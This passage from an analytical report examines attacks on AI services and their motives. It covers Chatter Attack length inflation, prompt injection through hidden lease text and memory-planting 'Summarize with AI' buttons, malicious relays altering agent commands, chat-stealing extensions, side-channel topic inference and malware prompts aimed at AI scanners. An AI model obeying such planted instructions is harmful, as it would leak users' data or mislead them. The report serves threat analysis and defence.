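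An outage by itself is even weaker evidence of an attack. DeepSeek's longest outage, in March 2026, lasted over seven hours, and the company did not say what caused it, according to The Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek Suffers Longest Outage*. In September, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had problems at almost the same time. The timing suggested a fault in shared infrastructure, according to To Thema Online's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini*.

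Bluesky, a social network, confirmed that a DDoS attack hit it for about 24 hours in August 2026. TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026) reports that the 313 Team, a group it describes as Iran-backed, claimed responsibility, but Bluesky did not name an attacker. The 313 Team's claim is about as well supported as Anonymous Sudan's was in November 2023, before investigators published evidence from that group's records.

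### What a long answer costs

Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot subscription and sends it 100 short questions a day, and the answers average 424 tokens. If the sender can stretch the answers to 13,346 tokens, the provider must generate over 30 times as many tokens for the same $20. The table uses RAND's 2024 estimate that computing costs half a cent per thousand tokens, and Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 output.

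| | Tokens in 30 days | Provider's computing cost | Sender's bill, flat rate | Sender's bill, metered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 1.3 million | $6 | $20 | $51 |
| Stretched answers | 40 million | $200 | $20 | $1,600 |

With a subscription, the attacker spends $20 to cost the provider $200, and on a free service the attacker spends nothing. With metered billing, an attacker using their own account would pay the provider $1,600 for $200 worth of computing, so the provider would profit from the attack.

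Metered billing protects the provider but not necessarily its customers. If someone hides text in a lease that makes the model write a longer answer, the firm behind the contract-checking app pays for the extra length. A dishonest relay could also add such text to its customers' requests, and would have an obvious financial motive if it charges by the token.

### The Chatter Attack experiments

The two answer lengths in the example come from experiments in *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026). A model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer. If the chance of stopping were 1 in 400 after every token, the average answer would be 400 tokens long, and if it were 1 in 13,000, the average would be 13,000.

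Earlier attacks tried to suppress the end marker directly or make the model repeat a phrase. Miao and colleagues instead make the model doubt itself. They search for about 20 tokens to put in front of the question, choosing the ones that make this sum as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{doubt}} + 10\,L_{\text{attention}} + L_{\text{entropy}}$$

The first term falls when the model is more likely to begin with a doubtful phrase, such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist". The second falls when the model continues to attend to that phrase after words like "wait" and "however". The third falls when the model's predictions of what comes next are less certain.

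In one example, the question was how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The added text was mostly gibberish, but it mentioned a "Golf swap algorithm" and encryption. The correct answer was $10, but the model tried to work out how to encrypt something with this algorithm until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

The table shows average answer lengths on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

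| Model | Attacker's access | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Weights | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5× |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weights | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8× |
| QwQ-32B | Weights | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | API queries | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9× |
| OpenAI's o3 | API, with text developed on gpt-oss-20b | 363 | 798 | 2.2× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | API, with text developed on the 7B model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2× |

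The attack had its largest effect on a small model whose weights the attacker could inspect. Against o3, it only about doubled the length of a short answer.

An attacker who can choose the question may not need the trick. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 6,000 tokens for an ordinary task on Terminal Bench, which tests work at the command line. That is twice as many as it wrote when the trick was used on school mathematics. The trick lengthened responses to the harder tasks too, to about 15,300 tokens, but an attacker can get much of that length just by asking for something difficult.

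The trick would be more useful to an attacker who must wait for someone else to ask the question, as with the hidden text in the lease. But the experiments put the added text directly before a question, so it might work less well inside a long document.

Miao and colleagues suggest that attackers could be malicious users or business competitors, but they cite no attack of this kind outside experiments. Their evidence shows that such attacks are possible, but it is little help in judging whether anyone wants to carry them out.

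### How limits change the attacker's return

Miao and colleagues also ran the 7B model on a single Nvidia A800 chip to imitate a commercial service. When a tenth of the requests were attacks, the number of requests running at once rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and honest users waited longer for their answers to begin.

| Defence during the attack | Requests running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| At most 8,192 tokens per answer | 6.2 |
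| At most 20 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute for each user | 16.4 |
| $5 spending cap, attacker uses one account | 13.2 |
| $5 spending cap, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 |

The length limit helped most because it caps the damage from each request, though it can also cut off honest users' long answers. The rate limit hardly helped, since the attacker sends few requests. Small differences in the table may be noise. When the researchers blocked suspicious internet addresses and the attacker switched between addresses, the load was higher than with no defence.

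The spending cap did little to reduce the load, but it greatly limits what an attacker can achieve for their money. In the experiment, $5 bought about 100,000 tokens, enough for seven stretched answers. An attacker with 20 free trial accounts could therefore use 2 million tokens, which RAND's estimate puts at about $10 of computing. If each account cost even $1 to open, the attacker would spend $20 to cause that $10 loss.

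A monthly allowance does the same for subscriptions. With a limit of 4 million tokens, a subscriber paying $20 a month could not use more than $20 worth of computing. A limit of 10,000 tokens per minute is much looser than it sounds, because someone who used the full amount for 24 hours would get 14.4 million tokens, which would cost the provider $72.

These calculations assume that the attacker cares about the money. Someone who wants to slow the service may accept a loss, but would need many more requests to slow thousands of chips than to slow one, and at that volume the attack would look much like a flood. Limits on answers and spending do little against an ordinary flood, which can overwhelm the servers in front of the model without a paid account.

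### Extortion, sabotage and leaks

An attacker can also demand money to stop a disruption. In June 2023, Anonymous Sudan attacked Microsoft and asked for $1 million to end the attack and teach Microsoft's experts how to repel it. Microsoft employees told Peterson that the outages had cost the company millions. Paying the group might not have prevented further attacks, because more than 100 people had used its tool, including paying customers who could have attacked Microsoft next. The demands on OpenAI that Peterson describes were about its conduct, not money.

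Sabotage and embarrassing leaks can begin with the same access as theft. A saboteur with the Hacktron researchers' access to OpenAI's private code could have proposed a damaging change, though somebody at OpenAI would have had to accept it. Someone who wanted to embarrass the company could have published the code, while a rival would have kept quiet about it. How an intruder uses stolen material can therefore be better evidence of motive than how they got it.

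### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later, police detained a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn the building down, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. Nobody was hurt.

Prosecutors say the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, believed that AI could cause human extinction. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* reports that investigators found a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior AI figures. Before the attack, he had published essays about extinction, including one that praised people willing to kill for their ideas, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). PauseAI, a group that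 campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack and said his only involvement with the group was posting 34 messages on its public chat server.

Writing from before an attack is better evidence of motive than a later claim, whose author may want publicity. But the court had not yet tested this evidence in July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and details emerged about the suspect's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Police also detained two people over a separate shooting at Altman's home. Early reports gave no motive for the shooting, and it was unclear whether it was connected to the firebombing.

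## How are users attacked through the services they rely on?

Suppose an attacker takes over the AI account of the employee who compared the two leases. The attacker can read her past conversations, which may cover her health as well as the company's contracts. If she has connected her mailbox and shared drive, the attacker can ask the assistant to search those too. A developer's account may be even more useful to an attacker, because developers sometimes paste in code that contains API keys, and their agents may have permission to run commands on their computers.

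An attacker can often get some of this without taking over the account or breaking into the provider. It may be enough to control a program the user has installed, a document the assistant reads, or a machine that carries the traffic.

### Browser extensions that copied conversations

In December 2025, researchers found two Chrome extensions that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* explains that the extensions were altered versions of AITOPIA, a legitimate product that adds a chatbot to the side of any web page. The chatbot worked, so users had little reason to be suspicious. One extension had over 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google, and the other had over 300,000 users.

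After installation, the extensions worked like this:

1. A message asked the user to share "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data".
2. If the user agreed, the extension checked whether the address of the current page contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek".
3. When it did, the extension copied the user's prompts and the model's answers from the page.
4. Every 30 minutes, the extension sent these to the operators' server, along with the addresses of the pages open in the browser.

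Anyone who removed one of the extensions saw a page offering the other. Microsoft adds that users could switch off the data collection, but later updates switched it back on. Some AI-driven browsers downloaded the extensions without their users' approval.

There were probably fewer than 900,000 victims, since some people may have installed both extensions. But Microsoft's security software detected activity in more than 20,000 organisations, so there were certainly victims. The extensions were no longer available by late January 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026).

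Nobody has publicly identified the operators. OX Security suggests that they could use the data for corporate espionage, identity theft or phishing, or sell it. The operators collected data from everyone who installed the extensions, which suits someone selling data in bulk better than someone spying on a particular company. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension with millions of installations, had also been used to spy on AI chats. The security firm Secure Annex calls the practice "prompt poaching".

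### Hidden instructions and planted advice

Prompt injection works because a model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and can mistake text in a document for an instruction from the user. An attacker might use white text at the foot of the lease to instruct the employee's assistant to find password-reset messages in her mailbox and forward them to him. This works only if the assistant can read the mailbox and send data out. Without those tools, the hidden text could still make the assistant report that the two leases are identical.

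Advertising is the best-measured use of planted prompts on real users. Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many assistants now store facts about a user between conversations, so one planted sentence could affect advice weeks later.

Some companies hid prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies included health and finance sites and a security vendor. Free tools generate these buttons, so a marketing department can add them without understanding prompt injection.

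Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or whether any bought something as a result. The prompts worked better on some assistants than others, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases on its own assistant, Copilot. But the search covered only links in email, and most such buttons are presumably on websites.

Every sender Microsoft found was a real business, and the motive was plainly commercial. A company that wants customers has no particular wish to harm users, but they may still end up with bad medical or financial advice. A political campaign could use the same button to make an assistant favour a partisan news site.

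### The LiteLLM compromise

Users also depend on software they have never heard of. The contract-checking app might reach its provider through LiteLLM, and the employee would have no way of knowing. TeamPCP says LiteLLM is one of the coding projects it tampered with. In March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

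*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to a stolen token that let its holder publish new versions of the software. The thieves got the token through an earlier attack on Trivy, which scans software for security flaws. Companies that installed the malicious versions then had their own secrets stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the program hidden in those versions SANDCLOCK and says it took Amazon keys and GitHub tokens from the machines where developers build their software.

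Google's incident responders worked on numerous cases linked to TeamPCP's attacks. Google doesn't say how many cases involved LiteLLM or how many victims lost AI keys. TeamPCP had reason to care most about companies that could pay, because its partners included extortion gangs.

A company could have avoided the malicious versions by waiting before it updated, but waiting also delays security fixes. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let any user of a company's LiteLLM server make the server send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose. A company that was slow to install that update left its keys exposed.

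Attackers have also disguised malicious code as add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. These add-ons, called skills, could download more malware or send out the user's files. OpenClaw now scans every skill in its public marketplace.

### Guessing topics from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of an answer but not their length. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, often one token at a time, and encryption adds a fixed amount *C* to each piece:

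$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + C$$

If each packet carried one word plus 20 bytes of overhead, "The tenant shall pay" would travel as packets of about 23, 27, 26 and 24 bytes, counting the spaces. Someone watching the network can't read the words, but can compare the pattern of sizes and delays with patterns from known conversations.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

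For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that subject. The share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

where *r* is the share of target conversations the eavesdropper finds and *f* is the share of other conversations flagged by mistake.

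The published figures fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among them would make *f* about 0.00043. With *r* at 0.2, precision would then drop from 100 percent to 4.5 percent, and the eavesdropper would wrongly flag about 21 conversations for every one flagged correctly. The test is therefore too small to show that the attack would work on a whole country's traffic. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection, but they note that a real eavesdropper could collect more training data and watch the same person repeatedly.

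After the researchers warned providers in June 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length. On one model, this lowered the attack's combined score for precision and coverage only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, but McDonald and Bar Or think it probably removes the practical risk for now.

The attacker is likely to be a government, an internet company or someone on the same café network, trying to find out who is discussing a forbidden subject. The researchers recorded only their own traffic, so the experiment had no victims and doesn't show that any government uses this attack.

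### What can a relay do to its customers?

Relays often get their access to AI services from stolen keys or pooled accounts, and they can also expose their customers' conversations. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a relay ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider. The operator can therefore read the whole conversation on the relay's machine, including any passwords in it.

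The operator can copy all this without leaving any sign in the answers, or change the answers on their way back. In one example, a model tells a coding agent to install a common package called "requests". A malicious relay changes the name to "reqeusts", a package the attacker has published. The agent then installs the attacker's package with the developer's permissions. Providers don't sign their models' instructions to tools, so the agent can't check where the command came from.

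In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays by running a coding agent with planted credentials through each. Nine relays, one of them paid, inserted malicious code. Seventeen used a planted Amazon key, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet held less than $50, so the relay's operator was probably searching all the traffic for anything of value.

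Two relays tried to avoid detection. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. Both programming languages are popular for cryptocurrency software, which may explain the choice.

Even an honest relay can expose its customers, because it may buy access from another relay that the customers know nothing about. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began to pass through them. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens and received 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so a criminal operating the relay could have altered one command and probably taken control of the computer.

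Xie and colleagues propose handling customers' text in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the relay's operator can't read. The customer's software checks the enclave before sending anything, and the delay is about six milliseconds per request. This would help an honest operator prove its honesty, but an operator who makes money from customers' secrets has no reason to install it. If providers signed their answers, customers could detect changes, but the relay could still copy everything.

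### Do relays deliver what they sell?

A relay can also cheat by delivering a cheaper model than the customer paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 relays whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested three of the relays closely. They ordered eight models from each, then used software that identifies a model from its answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the software identified a different model from the one ordered. One relay's GPT-4o-mini, for instance, looked like a small open model from the Qwen family.

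In four of the 11 cases, the relay seemed to supply a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest operator would have little reason to do that, so careless routing or a software error seems more likely than fraud.

The worst loss of quality may also have happened without a model swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37 percent through the relays. Yet the software identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. Perhaps the relays used different settings or cut the answers short.

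In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked each model 25 questions, five times each, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that cheap relays are worse.

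The test can also miss partial substitution. In simulations where a quarter of Astra's answers came from a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, it raised a flag only 4 percent of the time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag.

Wu and colleagues also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. One question came to 36 tokens at OpenAI and about 4,400 at three of the relays. The relays may have added their own long instructions to each request or misreported the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and it did charge for the extra tokens. A customer who compares only prices per token would miss the difference in token counts.

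### Why don't the relay studies conflict?

Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 answers to harmless coding and setup requests and confirmed no injected content. This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, who caught nine relays, because the studies tested different services in different ways.

| Study | Where the relays came from | What the researchers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Online marketplaces and public communities, mostly Chinese-language | Coding tasks, with planted secrets and an agent that ran every command |
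| Zhang and colleagues | Addresses in published research code | Exam questions and harmful requests |
| Wu and colleagues | Sites in English with public prices that accept cards or PayPal | Separate harmless questions, with no secrets, and no commands run |

Eight of the nine malicious relays in Liu and colleagues' study were free. Among the paid ones, the rate was only 1 in 28. If the same rate applied to the paid services that Wu and colleagues tested, the chance of finding no malicious relay among 20 would be

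$$\left(\frac{27}{28}\right)^{20} \approx 0.48$$

So even with a perfect test, they had about a 50% chance of finding none. The 3,332 answers make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all came from the same 20 businesses.

Wu and colleagues' test could also have missed a malicious relay. They scheduled well over 50 requests for most relays, which might have been enough to trigger the relay that activates after 50. But the test could not have triggered the one that activates only for an unsupervised agent working on Rust or Go. A relay that steals credentials would also have gone undetected, because the requests contained no credentials.

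The findings about quality are more consistent. Both Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found relays whose answers differed clearly from the official ones, but neither could prove that the operators intended to deceive. The obvious motive would be to avoid paying for the better model.

### When is the user the real target?

One way to tell whether an attacker is after a particular user is to ask whether another user would have done just as well. TeamPCP could extort money from any company whose keys it stole. The firms behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons wanted any customers they could get, and whoever ran the relay that emptied the planted wallet didn't know whose it was. In the Hacktron break-in, the OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts mattered only because they led to the company's code.

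A government might target specific users because they discuss forbidden subjects. Whisper Leak is the clearest example of an attack suited to finding them, and the evidence for it comes from an experiment. Most documented attacks on real users are consistent with attackers seeking money or information to sell, though surveillance would be harder to notice than a stolen wallet.

Simple precautions work better against attackers who would accept any victim than against those who want a particular person's data. A developer who approves each command and keeps passwords out of prompts is a less rewarding target than a developer running one of the 401 unsupervised sessions, and a thief will probably move on. Someone who wants to know what one dissident asks a chatbot has more reason to keep trying, and may not need to attack the service if the conversations are for sale. The malicious Chrome extensions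 attached a permanent identifier to each user's chats and browsing history, so a buyer could find everything the extensions had collected from one person.

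## How well does the evidence show which motives are common?

Nobody has a random sample of attacks on AI services. The public evidence comes from people who each saw some of the attacks and had their own reasons for publishing.

| Source | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' threat reports | Activity on the provider's own service, including prompts and payment details | Attacks on other companies, and spies nobody noticed | Looking vigilant, influencing policy, selling security products |
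| Government advisories | Patterns across several companies, sometimes with secret intelligence | Small crimes | Supporting trade and security policy |
| Honeypots | Automated attacks on exposed machines | Insiders, and anyone after a particular company | Usually selling protection |
| Court filings | Names, payments and private messages | Attackers nobody has identified | Winning the case |
| Incident databases | Many cases in one format, sometimes with motives | Attacks that victims never noticed or reported | Promoting the publisher's security services |
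| Laboratory attacks | What is possible, and at what cost | Whether anyone wants to do it | Publishing a striking result |
| Surveys of practitioners | How companies set up their systems | Whatever respondents don't know or won't admit | Showing that the topic needs more research |

According to CyberInsider, Google's reports draw on investigations by Mandiant (Google's incident-response business), the tracking of known groups, and detections on Google's own platforms. Google still chooses which cases to describe, and SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) points out that the company both develops Gemini and looks for the people who abuse it.

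In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic explains that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical. Six of the seven subjects covered are forms of misuse, such as fraud and surveillance, and only distillation is an attack on Anthropic itself. Counting the motives in these cases would mostly measure what Anthropic considers worth publishing.

The sources also overlap. The US agencies' advisory on distillation presumably relied partly on providers' logs, and newspapers repeat what the agencies and providers report, so three accounts of one campaign can be mistaken for three independent pieces of evidence.

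### Loud attacks and quiet ones

Espionage can go unnoticed for years, unlike an outage, which customers notice within minutes. UNC6508, a China-linked group, had broken into North American medical and military research organisations by September 2023 and stayed active until November 2025. Paganini (2026), in *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*, attributes the long stay more to the defenders' lack of visibility than to the group's skill. The group also targeted AI research, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America*.

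Large thefts are also easier to notice than small ones, and few companies would hire Mandiant to investigate a $200 loss. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Mandiant handled LLMjacking cases with over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and one that reached $1 million in total.

Careless attackers are probably overrepresented too. Google found one fully automated attack system because its operator had left a server open to the internet. Automated attack tools currently produce conspicuous traffic, but Google expects them to become stealthier, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. If that happens, the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number rises.

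An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a provider faces 180 attacks in a year:

| Motive | Attacks | Share noticed | Share of those published | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Resources | 60 | 50% | 30% | 9 |
| Harm | 20 | 100% | 90% | 18 |

The public cases rank the motives in exactly the wrong order. An analyst who knew the percentages could correct for this by working backwards:

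$$\text{attacks} = \frac{\text{public cases}}{\text{share noticed} \times \text{share published}} = \frac{4}{0.10 \times 0.40} = 100$$

But if the analyst believed that the provider notices 40 percent of the attacks made for advantage, the same four cases would imply only 25 attacks, and resources would look like the most common motive. The ranking of the two motives switches when the provider notices about 17 percent. To rank them, an analyst would therefore need a fairly good estimate of how many spies and copiers go unnoticed, which is hard to get because there is no record of them.

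### One campaign or 28.8 million requests?

The choice of unit can also change the ranking. Anthropic's case against operators affiliated with Alibaba can be counted as one campaign, almost 25,000 accounts, or 28.8 million exchanges. The Google engineer Linwei Ding is one thief, however many files he took. If an analyst counts campaigns, the two cases count equally, but if the analyst counts accounts or exchanges, distillation far outnumbers everything else.

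In Google's reports, too, a larger number of prompts doesn't mean that proportionally more people wanted to copy Gemini. In February 2026, Google described an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning with over 100,000 prompts. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* says that in September Google described a distillation campaign with over 100 million prompts, spread across thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts.

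Honeypots usually count sessions, and one automated scanner can open thousands. The 35,000 sessions that Pillar's decoys logged are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers there were.

### Guessing why

Attackers rarely explain themselves, so analysts infer motives from behaviour. Google inferred the purpose of the 100,000-prompt campaign from the range of its questions. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) called model extraction "a type of corporate espionage", but the company's full report attributed such attempts to researchers as well as companies, and a researcher might only have been curious.

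Press coverage changed the reported motive further. The News International's *Gemini AI* described the copying as espionage by actors in China, Russia and North Korea. Google had linked groups from those countries to other uses of Gemini, such as phishing, but not to the copying. Google may have made this mistake easier by being vague about who was responsible. Futurism's *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission* criticizes Google for barely identifying the culprits.

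Anthropic says AI has made technical skill an unreliable clue to who is behind an attack. It also reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, stole AI API keys from their victims. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner might not have been able to distinguish this from use by a reseller's customers. An analyst who saw only the bill would probably have recorded theft of resources and missed the extortion it supported.

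### Google's statement about state attackers

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that during 2025 it "did not observe any direct attacks on frontier models" by the groups it tracks. These include advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hackers, and groups that run propaganda campaigns. Google also says in the report's summary that it saw no direct attacks by state-backed hackers on generative AI products.

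The same report describes groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Gemini for research, phishing and malware. Google was clearly watching these groups, so the statement is good evidence that they made no obvious attempt to break in.

It is weaker evidence about quiet attempts. If states made *n* attempts and Google had a probability *d* of noticing each one, the chance that it noticed none would be

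$$(1 - d)^n$$

If Google had a 50 percent chance of noticing each of five attempts, it would have missed all five 3 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent if the chance were 10 percent. These figures treat each attempt as independent, but a group that evades detection once can probably do so again, so the real chance of missing everything could be higher.

The statement also covers only tracked groups. According to SecurityWeek, Google began tracking UNC6508 in early 2025, more than a year after the group's first known intrusion. In 2024, Google could truthfully have said that it had seen no tracked group inside those research networks.

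Google doesn't explain what makes an attack "direct", but it evidently doesn't count distillation, which it discusses separately. The NSA, CISA and FBI think the Chinese government probably knew that companies were distilling American models. Their advisory doesn't contradict Google, because knowing about a campaign is different from ordering it. A government that can benefit from what its companies copy also has less reason to send hackers after the same abilities.

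Google's later reports qualify the statement but don't contradict it. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said attackers were targeting the software that connects models to other systems. Resilience describes how hard the models are to break into, so we can't infer from it who has tried. Google also described two China-linked groups that sought premium AI accounts in bulk, which would take resources from providers even if Google doesn't count it as a direct attack.

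By September, Google was reporting more thefts of models and AI research from other kinds of organisation, by both spies and extortionists. ITmedia mentions a healthcare organisation that lost its own AI models and research data to thieves who demanded a ransom, and an AI media company whose stolen source code and prompts were used for extortion.

In November, Google reported that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a North Korean group, attacked cryptocurrency platforms through Claude Code. The group changed the tool's settings so that it would download a backdoor when started, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. This was a state-backed attack through a generative AI product, but the victims were the product's users. Google's broader wording from February would be harder to defend for 2026 than the narrower claim about frontier models.

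### Do real attackers use the methods researchers study?

Laboratory experiments reveal little about attackers' motives if real attackers use other methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, argued that "Real attackers don't compute gradients" and could not identify one who did. A gradient measures how a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output, so an attacker can use it to find an efficient way to fool the model. Calculating it exactly requires the model's weights. A spammer can try to get past a filter without a gradient by misspelling a few words, then trying again if that fails.

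*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these systems' weights, and the systems aren't designed to accept queries from them. The more practical attacks use simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of practitioners about how much access outsiders have in practice. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and received 271 responses, 201 of them complete. About half of the respondents had models in production, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The researchers compared the answers with six kinds of attack, including model stealing, poisoning (corrupting training data) and evasion (altering an input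 so that a model misjudges it).

All six attacks were possible against some of the respondents' systems, but researchers often assumed more access than an attacker would have. Evasion using the model's weights would have been possible in only 4.1 percent of cases, and evasion without them in 34.6 percent. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data. Fewer than 11 percent of respondents got that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might be able to tamper with it.

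There was a similar mismatch in the number of queries that model stealing requires:

| Queries | Model-stealing papers that needed this many | Respondents who allowed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | About 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | About 16% |

The other 19 percent didn't answer. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. About 24 percent of respondents allowed at least 1,000.

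The survey's results on queries don't apply well to frontier services. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and a frontier provider sells queries to almost anyone who will pay. The largest distillation campaigns used tens of millions of queries or more, so earlier researchers may have assumed less access than attackers have to these services.

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how easily they would detect an attack, which is the figure missing from the invented example above. The answers were spread so evenly around the middle of the 100-point scale that the researchers considered them uninformative and left them out of the analysis.

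The usual reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that defences must also withstand attacks that nobody has used yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supports this argument by examining nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and getting around seven of them with newly developed techniques. A defence that works only because attackers haven't adapted may fail once they have a reason to.

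Recent evidence supports both sides. Model extraction was a laboratory exercise in 2016, and ten years later providers say companies are copying their models on an industrial scale. Criminals have also started attacking AI defences. TeamPCP's malware DUSTMAKER has extreme prompts hidden in its code comments. Google thinks they are meant to trigger an AI security scanner's safety features and stop it from analysing the code. This is a real evasion attack, but such prompts can be written without computing gradients.

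Real attackers might also get similar results with simpler methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, instead of calculating which changes to make. If so, a gradient-based experiment can still reveal a weakness criminals could exploit, though its estimate of the work they would need may be wrong.

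Attackers probably prefer simple methods largely because they cost less. AI is making complicated methods cheaper, but it is making simple ones cheaper too. In November 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale.

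## How should a threat model weight the motives?

One way to weight a motive is by the loss it can be expected to cause. The expected loss from a threat is how often attackers try it, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when one does. Adding these up over everyone who might attack, and every reason they might have, gives

$$E = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} n_{a,m}\; p_{a,m}\; d_{a,m}$$

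Here *a* is an actor, such as a criminal group, and *m* is a motive. For each pair of actor and motive, *n* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the current defences, and *d* is the average damage from a success. The sum separates actors from motives because the same break-in can do very different amounts of damage depending on the motive. A spy who gets into a provider's servers wants them to keep running, while a saboteur with the same access might wipe them.

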